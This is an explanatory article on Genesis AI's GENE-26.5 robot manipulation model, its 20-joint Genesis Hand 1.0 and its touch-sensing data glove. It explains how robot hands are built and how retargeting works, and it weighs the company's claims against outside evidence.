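# Genesis AI's GENE-26.5 robot model and dexterous hand

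## What Genesis AI released in May 2026

GENE-26.5 is an AI model that controls robot arms and hands. Genesis AI, a robotics company with offices in Paris and San Carlos, California, announced it on 6 May 2026. The number in the name stands for the year and month of release. The company describes GENE-26.5 as a robotics foundation model, meaning a large model that learns from varied data and can then control robots across many tasks. It is the first of a planned family called GENE.

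In its press release *GENE 26.5* (2026), Genesis AI presented the model, a human-sized robot hand and a system for collecting training data. The system centres on a glove with touch sensors, which people wear while doing their ordinary jobs. The rest of the data is video from wearable cameras and the internet. In the accompanying film, robots cook a 20-step meal, make a smoothie, pipette liquids in a laboratory, bundle wires, solve a Rubik's cube, sort four objects held in one hand and play the piano.

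According to Genesis AI's research post *GENE-26.5* (7 May 2026), a single model performed these tasks at normal speed with one set of weights (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), except for piano playing, where a separately trained model moved the fingers. At release, GENE-26.5 ran on hardware other than the company's new hand, Genesis Hand 1.0, which the company called the next step in its hardware plans. Co-founder Théophile Gervet said in Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans* that the company was showing separate components and would unveil a complete robot later.

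### What outsiders could obtain

Genesis AI did not release weights, code or a technical paper for GENE-26.5, so outsiders could watch the model but not run it. The company's suggested citation for the work is its own blog, which in June 2026 listed two research posts, one on GENE-26.5 and one on its simulator. Genesis AI gave no price or delivery date for the hand. It was offering the glove to partner firms whose staff would wear it at work.

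Genesis AI's simulator, *Genesis World*, was the only part that anyone could download. It imitates the physics of robots and objects, and its software page lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change the code freely. It began as an academic project in December 2024, and the company announced version 1.0 on 27 May 2026, three weeks after the model. The package does not include GENE. In its launch announcement a year earlier, the company said it planned to open-source components of both its data engine and its foundation model (Genesis AI, 2025). It did not return to that plan in May 2026.

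Without access, no outside laboratory can repeat a task, swap the tomato for a softer one or count the failures. A clip of a successful attempt doesn't show how many others failed. For similar reasons, Pei (2026), a researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, separates company-reported results from controlled experiments in the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, and notes that readers cannot work out missing trial counts from a headline score. Nearly every figure about GENE-26.5 is company-reported.

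### The company

Genesis AI's founders are Zhou Xian, its chief executive, who came from Carnegie Mellon University, and Gervet, its president, a former research scientist at the French AI company Mistral AI. Accounts of the founding date differ. Dina (2026), in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*, gives 2024, Mugglehead gives December 2024, and Dawn's *French startup unveils AI model for robots, human-like hand* (2026) gives early 2025. In Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), the founders recall releasing the first version of the simulator before they started the company. The simulator project dates from December 2024, so the company can hardly have been founded before the last weeks of that year.

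Genesis AI came into public view on 1 July 2025 with $105 million in seed funding. The venture capital firms Eclipse and Khosla Ventures led the round, joined by the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the investment firm HSG, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel. Dawn noted that the sum matched Mistral AI's record seed round. The company's American office was in Palo Alto at the time and had moved to San Carlos by May 2026. The team then numbered about 60, according to a Business Insider interview with Zhou cited in Outlook Business' *Can Robots Really Cook & Play Piano Like Humans?* The complete robot, Eno, followed in June 2026, and a $500 million funding round in November.

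### Why manipulation is hard

Manipulation is the use of hands or grippers to move and change objects. Genesis AI calls it the hardest unsolved problem in robotics, and argues this by comparing manipulation with two things robots already do fairly well.

One is navigation. A robot driving through a warehouse has to avoid obstacles, so it needs to know where a crate stands but not how heavy or slippery it is. The other is walking, which does involve contact. On an ordinary factory floor that contact is forgiving, because the floor stays still, each step resembles the last, and the robot can often correct a bad step with the next one. On ice or loose rubble, however, a legged robot also meets contact it cannot predict.

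In manipulation, the task is to control contact with an object. To crack an egg, a robot has to press hard enough to break the shell but gently enough not to crush it, without knowing the shell's exact shape or strength. If it presses too hard, it can't undo the damage. Small positioning errors can also ruin a task. If a pipette comes down a few millimetres to one side of its plastic tip, it misses the tip and the rest of the experiment fails.

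Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a robot completes each step of a 20-step recipe 95% of the time and cannot repair mistakes, it will finish the whole recipe only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of GENE-26.5. But the company's cooking demonstration has more than 20 subtasks, so a skill that looks dependable in a ten-second clip may still fail far too often to complete the full meal.

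For decades, Pei writes, multi-fingered hands were fragile and expensive (the well-known Shadow Dexterous Hand costs more than $100,000), training data were scarce, and learning methods mostly mastered a single task in simulation. All three problems eased between 2024 and 2026. Genesis AI was therefore entering a fast-moving field in which several groups were already producing cheaper hands or much larger collections of human data.

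### How a robot learns a task

Most industrial robots today do not learn in this sense. The research group Epoch AI notes that they follow scripts or are remotely controlled by a person. A scripted welding arm makes the same motion whether or not the part is in front of it.

A learning robot instead has a **policy**, a trained program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Similarly, a person carrying a full cup of coffee watches the surface and slows down when it starts to tilt. Many earlier policies covered one task each, but a **robotics foundation model** is supposed to cover many, including unfamiliar ones.

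The policy's job gets harder with more **degrees of freedom**, the independent ways in which joints can move. A hinged door has one, and a human shoulder has three, since the arm can swing forwards, lift sideways and twist. Genesis Hand 1.0 has 20 powered degrees of freedom, so a policy that controls two hands must set 40 finger movements at every moment. Pei warns that some manufacturers include joints that merely follow another joint, as the last joint of a human finger tends to do, while others count only those that a motor moves independently.

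Developers usually teach a policy by showing it examples, which they usually collect through **teleoperation**, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records each run, or episode. Collecting examples this way is slow because the operator has to steer 20 joints by sight, without feeling the forces on the hand.

People could provide far more examples by doing their work on camera or in a sensor glove, but a robot can't easily copy the recorded movements because its body differs from a human's. Pei divides this difference, called the **embodiment gap**, into five parts: the shape of the hand, which is the most obvious; the meaning and order of the joint commands; the camera view and the layout of the touch sensors; the strength and friction of the joints; and the timing of the whole system. Engineers usually bridge the gap with retargeting, software that converts recorded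 hand motion into commands for a differently shaped robot hand.

After its general training, a model may still need **fine-tuning**, further training on a small amount of data for one task, much as an experienced driver might spend half an hour in a car park getting used to a rented van. A model that performs a task without this extra training does it **zero-shot**. Genesis AI's long-term aim, which it calls instant deployment, is to reduce fine-tuning until none is needed.

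The tasks in the May 2026 film had not reached that point. For most of the difficult skills, Genesis AI used up to an hour of task-specific robot data, or fewer than 200 episodes for skills that take under 20 seconds. If an hour of data is enough to teach a robot to handle a new tool, that is very little, and a factory could collect it. The film is evidence that the robot can learn quickly with practice, but not that it could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

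### "Human-level" and the whole system

Genesis AI's boldest claim, made in its press release, is that GENE-26.5 is the first robotic brain to give robots "human-level physical manipulation capabilities". Zhou added that robots could now do what only human hands had done before, and do it reliably and at scale. In its research post, the company claims less, placing the system near human level and calling it an early step towards human-level manipulation. Neither text defines "human-level" or compares the robot's speed and error rate with those of a person doing the same job. The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) attributes the human-level claim to the company throughout.

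Genesis AI argues that robots have long been clumsy because researchers tend to treat manipulation as a matter of training a better model. In the company's view, the model is one of several layers, along with the hand, the sensors, the control software, the data and the testing methods, and a weakness in any of them limits the result.

The company's main example is data. People demonstrate useful hand movements all day, but a two-fingered gripper cannot copy them, so researchers fall back on teleoperation, which requires dedicated operators and staged workplaces. Genesis AI proposes giving the robot a hand with the size, joints and soft surface of a human one. Recorded human movements should then need very little conversion.

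Training on recordings of human hands places new demands on the robot arm. When a person teleoperates a robot, the recording includes the robot's delays and inaccuracies, and the model learns to allow for them. A recording of a person's own hand includes neither, so the arm must follow commands quickly and accurately enough that its own delays and inaccuracies don't matter. The company wrote its own control software for the arms for this reason. It also does much of its testing in simulation, because every trial on a real robot takes minutes of somebody's time.

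Outside work supports the general idea. Pei also treats robot hands as a stack of interdependent layers, and cites a result from another system, Liber-0, in which a more human-like robot gained more from the same human data, as expected if Genesis AI's argument is right. But Pei concludes that general-purpose models do not remove the limits that a particular hand imposes on force, delay and contact. A hand of the right shape addresses the first part of the embodiment gap, but the other parts still need work.

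Genesis AI gave conflicting accounts of its progress. In the press release, it wrote that it had closed the gap, but in the research post it acknowledged that the hardware then running GENE-26.5 still left room to reduce it. The film cannot show which account is right, because the model was not yet running on the hand that the company built to close the gap.

### Five axes of difficulty

To choose its demonstrations, Genesis AI sorted the difficulty of manipulation into five axes. They describe what makes a task hard, without fixing a point at which a robot would count as human-level. The film has a clear example of each:

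- **Spatial precision** is how accurately the robot must place its fingers, an object or a tool. In the laboratory task it screws a cap one centimetre wide onto a tube.
- **Temporal composition** concerns when and how fast each movement happens. On the piano, the right key at the wrong moment is still a mistake.
- **Contact richness** is the number and variety of contacts at one time. One robot hand picks up four objects of different sizes, each with a different type of grasp, and holds them all together.
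- **Contact coordination** is how tightly those contacts must act in step. To turn a drinking straw the right way round within one hand, several fingers have to move together, and a finger that lags can drop or bend the straw.
- **Tool-mediated interaction** means extending the hand's reach with other objects, including in ways their makers did not intend. While moving diced tomatoes, the robot braces its knife against the cutting board to change its hold on it.

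The least obvious of these distinctions is between richness and coordination. A hand holding four objects has many contacts but little to synchronise, whereas the straw task has fewer contacts but needs much stricter timing. Most real jobs combine several axes. For instance, wrapping tape around a bundle of cables takes two hands working together on material that changes shape when either hand pulls.

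## The robot hand and how closely it matches a human one

Genesis AI designed its human-sized hand, Genesis Hand 1.0, so that robots could learn from recordings of people. In its research post, the company describes a soft covering on the palm and fingers that presses against objects much as skin does. According to Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*, the hand has 20 motors inside it and 20 powered degrees of freedom. The joints are back-drivable, so a finger gives way when something pushes it.

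The company announced the hand without giving its weight, grip force, speed or lifetime. Measurements of similar hands are therefore the best guide to its likely strengths and weaknesses.

### Motors in the hand or in the forearm

Most of the muscles that bend human fingers sit in the forearm and pull on tendons. Many robot hands work the same way. In the Shadow Dexterous Hand, according to the documentation page *Motor Unit*, 20 motors in the forearm each pull a pair of tendons, one for each direction of a joint's movement. Placing the motors in the forearm keeps the fingers slim and light and leaves room for larger motors. But tendons rub, stretch and go slack, as Pei notes, so the motor's position no longer gives the joint's exact angle. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the developers of ORCA, an open-source tendon hand, that it has to be re-tensioned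 manually after long use.

Genesis AI instead put the motors in the hand, an arrangement that hand makers call direct drive. This keeps the relation between motor and joint simple, so the hand is easier to simulate accurately. The hand also attaches at the wrist without a separate forearm unit, and it can weigh as little as a quarter as much as a tendon hand with its forearm. The main difficulty is space. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a rival tendon hand, argues that motors in the fingers or palm make a hand bulky and unlike a human one. Genesis AI appears to have avoided the bulk, but motors small enough to fit in a human-sized finger are usually weak.

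Gears can make up for weak motors. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the motor's turning force by about 100, minus friction, and divides its speed by 100. It also makes the joint hard to push from outside, because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the ratio. The small motors of the Shadow hand have a ratio of 131:1, so a push on the output has to overcome about 17,000 (131²) times the motor's own inertia. Shadow's engineers compensate by measuring the force in the tendons and controlling the motors so that they yield to a push.

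In strict engineering usage, a direct-drive motor has no gears. Makers of robot hands use the term more loosely, and Pei's category of direct-drive hands includes those with a small motor and gearbox at each joint. Genesis AI has not given a gear ratio for Hand 1.0, so the label alone is not enough to tell how easily its joints move when pushed.

*MIDAS Hand* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that direct-drive hands can differ widely in how easily their joints move when pushed. The researchers switched off the motors of three such hands, locked every joint but one, and pushed with a force gauge until the free joint moved. At the knuckle, their own MIDAS Hand needed a turning force of 0.02 newton-metres and the Sharpa Wave, a commercial hand, needed 0.35. At the tip of a 9-centimetre finger, those forces equal the weight of about 20 grams and 400 grams. The joints of the third hand, made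 by the Chinese company Wuji, did not move at all. That fits the hand directory Humanoid.Guide, which lists the first Wuji Hand as having self-locking joints.

A yielding joint helps because a robot never positions its fingers exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that a stiff finger closes 1 millimetre too far on a cup, and that the force rises by 10 newtons per millimetre. The cup then receives 10 newtons more than intended. If a soft covering and a yielding joint reduce the stiffness to 2 newtons per millimetre, the same error adds only 2 newtons. This is why Genesis AI combined back-drivable joints with soft skin.

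A back-drivable joint, which yields when pushed, needs current to hold a heavy object still. The heat in the motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the load roughly quadruples the heat. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, one finger of the MIDAS Hand lifted 1.2 kilograms without breaking, but its motor overheated shortly afterwards. A self-locking joint can hold a load without current. Honda reports that its own hand can exert 50 newtons at a fingertip for up to 150 seconds. Including the duration makes this figure more useful than a peak force alone.

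High gearing does increase force. *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes a hand with 17 powered joints that reached 29 newtons at a fingertip. The hand's designers judged this far more than ordinary grasping needs and proposed lower gear ratios to make the joints easier to push back. Such figures may not be comparable across hands, because *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found six different kinds of measurement labelled "fingertip force".

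Durability is harder to judge. A direct-drive hand has no tendons to fray, but its gears sit where they absorb every impact. MYBOTSHOP's reseller page *Wuji Robotic Hand* lists the Wuji Hand as rated for more than 300,000 grasps. A factory robot making ten grasps a minute would reach 300,000 in about 62 eight-hour shifts. Honda reports 450,000 test cycles, or about 94 shifts at that rate, but only 24,000 of them involved lifting 5 kilograms. The hands don't necessarily fail at those counts, but an employer would want much longer tests before replacing a worker's hands with them. The sensors may be the weaker part. In one case in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the touch sensing wore out roughly ten times sooner than the hand.

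### Comparing 20 joints with a human hand

Hand 1.0 has 20 degrees of freedom, which is close to the human number. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a trade overview, puts an adult hand at around 20 to 22 functional degrees of freedom. One way to reach 20 is to count four for each of the four fingers, since the knuckle bends and swings sideways and the two joints beyond it only bend, and then at least four for the thumb. Human palms also fold a little, as when someone cups a hand to hold water. Genesis AI has not published the hand's joint layout, so it is unclear whether Hand 1.0's palm can fold too.

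In July 2026 the firm Future Human Intelligence released a hand with 42 independent degrees of freedom, but the benefit of adding more probably shrinks well before that number. Pei cites a study by the electronics company Xiaomi of 1,827 factory procedures, in which hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved stable grasps 15 to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. The gains shrank beyond 23. Xiaomi sells its own 21-joint hand and the study was not a controlled academic experiment, so it is weak evidence for any exact number. Still, most of the leading hands of 2026 have 20 to 22 powered joints.

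Having as many joints as a human hand doesn't guarantee the same range of motion. The MIDAS Hand is close to average human size, but Zhu and colleagues calculated that its index finger can reach only 80% of the area that a human index finger reaches when it bends. The difference comes from the lengths of the finger segments and the limits of the joints. To support the claim that Hand 1.0 matches a human hand, Genesis AI would need to publish Hand 1.0's segment lengths and joint limits as well as its joint count.

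### From human fingertips to robot joint angles

Genesis AI wants a matched hand mainly in order to simplify retargeting. For most hands, a computer has to do it in several steps:

1. Cameras or a sensor glove locate points on the human hand. A common choice is 21 points, namely the wrist and four points along each finger.
2. Software expresses these points relative to the wrist, so that moving the whole arm does not look like moving the fingers.
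3. It may enlarge or shrink the measured hand to allow for the robot's size.
4. It searches for the robot joint angles that bring the robot's fingertips closest to the human ones, without going past the limits of any joint.
5. It sends those angles to the motors and repeats the process for the next moment.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem. *Kilohertz-Safe* (2026), which describes a fast method for it, sets out the general form. With a term for smooth movement added, a simple version is:

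minimise over q:  Σᵢ wᵢ ‖fᵢ(q) − s·vᵢ‖² + β ‖q − q₀‖²,  with every joint angle within its limits

Here q is the list of robot joint angles, 20 numbers for a hand like Genesis AI's. The function fᵢ(q) gives the position of the robot's fingertip i at those angles, vᵢ is the position of the human fingertip, and s adjusts for hand size. The first term adds up the squared distances between the robot's fingertips and their targets, with a weight wᵢ for how much each finger matters. The second term penalises a sudden jump from the previous angles, q₀, so that the hand doesn't twitch.

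If a robot hand had the same thumb as a person but every segment of its index finger were 10% longer, copying the person's joint angles would make it miss a pinch. When the person's thumb and index fingertip met 60 millimetres from the index knuckle, the robot's index fingertip would be 66 millimetres from the knuckle, missing the thumb by 6 millimetres.

Optimisation can correct this by bending the robot's finger more. If the human finger is modelled as two straight segments of 45 millimetres and the robot's as two of 49.5, the human's middle joint bends about 96 degrees to reach the thumb, and the robot's must bend about 105. The robot's knuckle must also open by about 4.5 degrees to keep the tip in line. The fingertips then meet, but the robot's finger is more sharply curled and may touch an object at a different angle.

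But if the robot's middle joint stops at 100 degrees, the fingertip cannot get closer than 63.6 millimetres to the knuckle, which leaves a gap of 3.6 millimetres that software cannot close. *PACT* (2026), which proposes designing a hand together with its retargeting software, makes the same point about hardware that cannot follow a human posture.

Scaling the whole hand creates a different problem. If software enlarges the recorded hand by 10%, fingertips that touched still touch, but a 50-millimetre grip on a jar widens to 55 millimetres and the robot drops the jar. These methods therefore treat pinches separately. In *Teleopit* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots remotely, one part of the objective copies the direction of each finger segment and ignores its length. Another part pulls the fingertips together when the operator pinches, but does not push them apart when the fingers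 move freely.

During teleoperation, a person watching the robot can also correct the software's errors, for example by squeezing a little further, but nobody can make these corrections to a recording afterward. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) identifies fingertip errors caused by differences in hand size as a particular problem for robots that act without human feedback. This matters a great deal for Genesis AI, which intends to learn mostly from people who never operate the robot.

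### How much a matched hand preserves

In its press release, Genesis AI said that its hardware "exactly matches the human hand" and described a 1:1:1 mapping between the human hand, the glove and the robot hand. The company was only slightly more cautious in its research post, where it wrote that Hand 1.0's design effectively removes the need for complex retargeting and gives "near-lossless" transfer of information from human demonstrations. It did not publish a measure of the loss.

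The argument is geometrically sound. If the robot's finger segments have the same lengths as the person's, and its joints turn about the same axes, copying the joint angles puts every fingertip in the right place. The 6-millimetre error in the pinch disappears, nobody has to choose a scaling, and the robot finger curls like the human one. It also touches the object at the same angle, which matching fingertip positions alone does not ensure.

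But the robot hand comes in only one size, so it can't match every worker's hand. If a worker's fingers are 10% shorter than the robot's, the same 6-millimetre error returns. The company could recruit only workers with hands of the right size, build robot hands in several sizes or keep some retargeting. The first option would leave it with less data than it hopes to collect, and the other two would weaken the claim that one mapping fits everyone.

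Work with another human-sized hand suggests that Hand 1.0 will still need some retargeting. The Sharpa Wave has 22 powered joints and a one-to-one human scale, according to Pei. *EgoForesight* (2026), a study of learning from video, still scaled the successive segments of each finger before fitting the Sharpa's joint angles, and measured the geometric mismatch that remained. Hand 1.0 may match the human hand more closely than the Sharpa does.

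Even if a robot hand has the same shape as a human one, joint angles alone are not enough to determine how hard it should squeeze. A person can hold an egg with 2 newtons of force or 10 with their fingers in almost the same positions. Genesis AI's glove therefore also has touch sensors, and the company says the robot hand can use the same sensing, which would let both hands record touch in the same way. The robot would still need motors and control software that can reproduce the recorded forces.

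Skin is difficult to copy too. A human fingertip spreads as it presses, and sweat and fine ridges affect its grip. Hand 1.0's soft covering should spread in a similar way, but Genesis AI has given no measurements of its friction or softness. If the covering is more slippery than skin, a robot that copies a person's grip exactly may drop what the person held.

Finally, the joints may stop short of human positions, move more slowly or weaken as the motors heat up. The company published delay measurements for its robot arms but not for the fingers. A fair test would copy recorded finger angles to Hand 1.0 without correction, count how often it completed several tasks, and then repeat the tasks with ordinary retargeting on the same hand. "Near-lossless" is a reasonable design goal, but it remains untested as a result until someone makes this comparison.

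### Which hand performed in the May videos

Many readers of the May coverage probably concluded that the film showed Hand 1.0. The press release announced the proprietary hand alongside the film but did not directly state that this hand performed the tasks. TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel* says that Genesis AI built the hands in the film. Vivian Sun, a Genesis AI vice-president, told TechRadar's reporter that "these hands" were proprietary to the company. AIChief's *Khosla-backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full stack, demo shows*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, also attributes the hands in the demonstration to Genesis AI's own designers.

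Genesis AI's research post contradicts the press coverage. The company wrote that GENE-26.5 ran on hardware other than Hand 1.0 at release and performed all the tasks on the same hardware platform, so none of the tasks used Hand 1.0. The post deserves more weight because it comes from the people who ran the robots and makes the company's achievement sound less complete.

The maker of the other hands is less certain. Neither May announcement names a manufacturer, and latex gloves cover the hands in the film's egg scene. In July 2026 the roboticist Chris Paxton identified the hands in a Genesis AI wiring video as Wuji hands. A Genesis AI post about its simulator offers some indirect support, since it lists Wuji, Sharpa and Genesis hands as three separate models. However, the list is equally evidence that the company works with Sharpa hands.

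The evidence for each video is as follows:

- **Cooking, smoothie-making, the straw flip, pipetting, the Rubik's cube and four-object grasping:** the hands were not Hand 1.0, by the company's own account. Their maker is unconfirmed.
- **Wire harnessing:** the company's account again rules out Hand 1.0. Paxton's identification makes Wuji the likely maker, provided that his post concerns the May video or the same equipment.
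- **Piano playing:** despite the separate model, Genesis AI includes the piano among the tasks that shared one hardware platform. The hands were therefore probably the same as in the other tasks.
- **The separate clip of Hand 1.0:** this does show the company's own hand, next to a human hand and in motion. It does not show GENE-26.5 using the hand for a task.

If Paxton is right about the May platform, Wuji hands probably performed all the tasks, since the company used one platform throughout. Nobody has established whether they were the first Wuji Hand or its successor. The successor has touch sensors and joints that yield, features that Genesis AI now advertises. The first hand has neither, so success with it would suggest that a good model can do a lot without them.

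### Rival hands in 2026

Zhou told TechCrunch that there were probably 50 or 100 robotic hand companies. Several sell or have announced hands with specifications similar to Hand 1.0's. The closest is the Wuji Hand 2, which Humanoid.Guide lists with 20 joints, back-drivable direct drive, touch sensors and a soft covering. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia and the German firm Agile Robots announced a research robot with two of these hands, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots' Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026).

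Inspire Robots, another Chinese manufacturer, presented its RH5MK1 at a robotics conference in the autumn. Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026) gives 0.05 newton-metres as the torque needed to push back its joints. That would make them much easier to move than the Sharpa knuckle, although the company may have measured the torque differently than Zhu and colleagues did.

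The Californian company 1X uses tendons in the hand of its household robot Neo, with motors in the forearm and touch sensors across the fingertips and other surfaces. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand* reports that 1X says it can make 10,000 hands in 2026. Like Genesis AI, 1X compares its hardware with people, claiming that the hand matches or exceeds human performance in fine manipulation.

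| Hand | Joints | Drive | Touch sensing | Published lifetime or price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Hand 1.0 | 20 powered | Direct, back-drivable | Can share the glove's sensing | None | Genesis AI |
| Wuji Hand | 20 powered | Direct, self-locking | None | Over 300,000 grasps; about $16,000 | MYBOTSHOP, Zhu and colleagues |
| Wuji Hand 2 | 20 | Direct, back-drivable | Yes | None found | Humanoid.Guide |
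| Sharpa Wave | 22 powered | Direct, back-drivable | On each finger | About $50,000 | Pei, Zhu and colleagues |
| Inspire RH5MK1 | 22 powered | Direct, back-drivable | Fingers and palm | None found | Gasgoo |
| 1X Neo hand | 25 | Tendons, forearm motors | Fingertips and other surfaces | None found | Dezeen |

Low-end hands are quickly getting cheaper. Pei lists a 22-joint hand, the Dex5-S, at about $6,500, and the parts for the MIDAS Hand cost less than $3,000. Human-sized hands with about 20 joints are therefore no longer rare, and Genesis AI will struggle to stand out on joint count or drive type. Its advantage may be that it pairs the hand with a glove of the same shape and sensors, which would let it use human recordings that fit other hands less well.

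## The sensor glove and the collection of human data

Genesis AI's glove records how a person's hand moves and where it presses while they work. Vivian Sun told TechRadar that the glove is thin and wireless and has its own camera. The person wears a second camera on their head. In an interview on the website of the American radio station KLIN, Théophile Gervet said the glove captures the exact movements of the fingers and wrists.

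### How the glove measures a hand

According to Genesis AI's research post, the glove tracks fingers with an electromagnetic field. The company has not described the layout of the parts. In most such trackers, one or more small coils, often on the back of the hand, produce a weak alternating magnetic field. Sensors at the fingertips measure the field, and software calculates the position of each fingertip from those readings.

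The field of a small coil weakens with the cube of the distance (B ∝ 1/r³), so a fingertip twice as far away receives a signal one eighth as strong. A single reading can't separate distance from direction, so trackers commonly use three coils at right angles and a sensor that measures along three axes. The resulting nine readings are enough to find the fingertip's position and orientation, which have three unknowns each. Because a finger has only about four degrees of freedom, software can then calculate the joint angles using the lengths of the wearer's finger segments.

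A magnetic field passes through skin, cloth and eggshell, so a magnetic tracker can follow fingertips that curl around an object and out of a camera's view. Its main weakness is metal, which distorts the field, and many of the jobs that Genesis AI wants to record involve metal tools or parts. Because field strength falls with the cube of distance, a 3% error in measured strength becomes an error of about 1% in distance, or 1.5 millimetres for a fingertip 15 centimetres from the coil. The company has published no accuracy figures for the glove.

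The glove senses touch through what Genesis AI's press release calls electronic skin, a flexible covering with pressure sensors spread across the hand. In common designs, pressure squeezes a thin layer and changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. The readings show which parts of the hand are touching an object and how hard. Genesis AI has not said how many points the glove measures, how often it measures them, or whether the sensors detect sideways forces, which give warning that an object is about to slip.

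The "1:1:1" mapping covers touch as well as movement. Each patch of sensors on the glove is supposed to have a counterpart on the robot's skin, so that pressure on the pad of the index finger gives the model the same input whether it comes from a worker's recording or from the robot. With a different robot hand, engineers would have to convert the pressures as well as the movements. In May 2026 the robot's part of this mapping was still a plan, since GENE-26.5 was not yet running on Genesis Hand 1.0.

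Genesis AI argues that a collection method limits both the amount and the quality of the data if it changes how people behave. The glove still has this problem, because even thin gloves dull the wearer's sense of touch. Someone handling fine wire may slow down or grip harder than usual, and the robot would learn to do the same.

### From a finger movement to a training example

One step in the laboratory film is to open a centrifuge by nudging a small button. Suppose that a technician wearing the glove does the same. Genesis AI lists vision, language, hand position and touch as the contents of its glove data, but it has not published its processing in detail. A typical route from the finger to the model would be:

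1. As the finger approaches the button, the field sensors measure the fingertip many times a second, and software converts the measurements into joint angles.
2. The touch sensors register nothing at first, then a rising pressure on the finger pad, then a fall as the lid opens and the finger withdraws.
3. The cameras record the centrifuge and the hand. Software can use the images to work out where the wrist is in the room, because the magnetic field only places the fingers relative to the hand.
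4. Software puts all the recordings on one clock. If the fingertip is moving at half a metre per second, a mismatch of 20 milliseconds puts it a centimetre away from where the video shows it.
5. A person or another AI model adds a description, such as "open the centrifuge".
6. If the robot hand differs from the technician's, retargeting software converts the joint angles.
7. The software cuts the recording into short pieces. Each piece pairs what the technician saw and felt at one moment with what the hand did next.

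In training, the model predicts the second half of each pair from the first. At 30 readings a second, one press of the button supplies about 30 nearly identical pairs. A skilled technician rarely misses the button, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a miss. A robot will miss more often, which is one reason to add some robot data.

### Three sources of human data

Genesis AI combines the glove recordings with egocentric video, from a camera on the person doing the work, and third-person video from the internet.

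| Source | What it records | What it misses | Relative quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove | Measured finger positions, touch, video and a description of the task | Anyone who isn't wearing a glove | Smallest |
| Egocentric video | The worker's own view, with finger positions that software estimates from the image | Touch, and fingers hidden behind the hand or an object | Larger |
| Third-person internet video | A vast range of people, places and tasks | Touch, precise finger positions and whatever the camera operator left out | Largest |

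The company says the three sources together span the "quality–quantity Pareto frontier", where a developer can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. For egg-cracking, internet videos can show thousands of kitchens, many kinds of bowl and several ways of striking the shell. Egocentric video adds the cook's view. But the thumb often disappears behind the egg as the shell opens, and no image directly measures how hard the fingers press. The glove can record both the thumb's movement and the fingers' force, but only in kitchens where someone wears it.

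Genesis AI hopes the model will learn the variety of the world from video and the details of contact from the glove. This requires the model to connect recordings that include touch data with recordings that do not.

The press release describes people wearing the glove during their usual work, while TechRadar reports that trainers put on the gloves and perform a task, such as making an egg, hundreds of times. Both accounts may be true of different recordings. Repeating one task is useful for teaching a difficult skill, but it shares some of the drawbacks that Genesis AI criticises in teleoperation, because it requires dedicated people and produces less variety than ordinary work.

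### The 200,000 hours

By May 2026 Genesis AI and its partners had collected more than 200,000 hours of data, equal to about a century of full-time work by one person at 2,000 hours a year. The company said the hours were spread "across these modalities" but did not disclose how many came from each source. Because it described all of them as collected with partners, it is unclear whether they include internet video.

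The split matters because the sources are so different. If glove data made up 5% of the total, the model would have had 10,000 hours of data with touch; at 50%, it would have had 100,000.

In November 2026, Dina relayed a TechCrunch report that more than 100 workers around the world wear the gloves and headset cameras. If 100 people each recorded four hours a day for 250 working days, they would produce 100,000 hours in a year. But in May the company was still engaging partners to bring the glove into workplaces, so gloves probably supplied a minority of the 200,000 hours, unless a much larger group had worn them earlier.

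Zhou said that the company would spend part of its new funding on expanding data collection and AI training (Marchandon and Sterling, 2026, *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*).

### What the glove costs and what it saves

Sun could not quote a price for the glove in May. A month later Popa (2026), in *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*, reported a cost of about $300 a pair. The company and its executives have made several comparisons, each with a different baseline:

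| Claim | Made in | Compared with | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 100 times cheaper | Genesis AI's press release | "Typical options" | Which products |
| 50 times less expensive | Sun's interview with TechRadar | The next product in the industry | Which product |
| 100 times cheaper | Sun's interview with TechRadar | Teleoperation | Whether this includes staff |
| Up to five times the collection efficiency, with better quality | Genesis AI's press release | Traditional teleoperation, in internal tests | The tasks, the average result and the measure of efficiency |

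The hardware claim is plausible if the "typical options" are teleoperated robots. A hundred times $300 is $30,000, which is close to the price of such a robot. The startup Sensei puts that price at $40,000 or more on its page on the website of Y Combinator, the startup investor. But Sensei also says that its own equipment for recording human demonstrations costs less than $300. That equipment may not measure fingers or touch as the glove does. Even so, cheap recording equipment is not unique to Genesis AI, and Sun's claim of a 50-fold advantage over the next product depends on what counts as a similar product.

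Popa also says teleoperation costs up to $6,000 an hour. At that rate, 200,000 hours would cost $1.2 billion, and just seven hours would cost more than a $40,000 robot. The figure must therefore either include much more than a robot and its operator or describe an extreme case.

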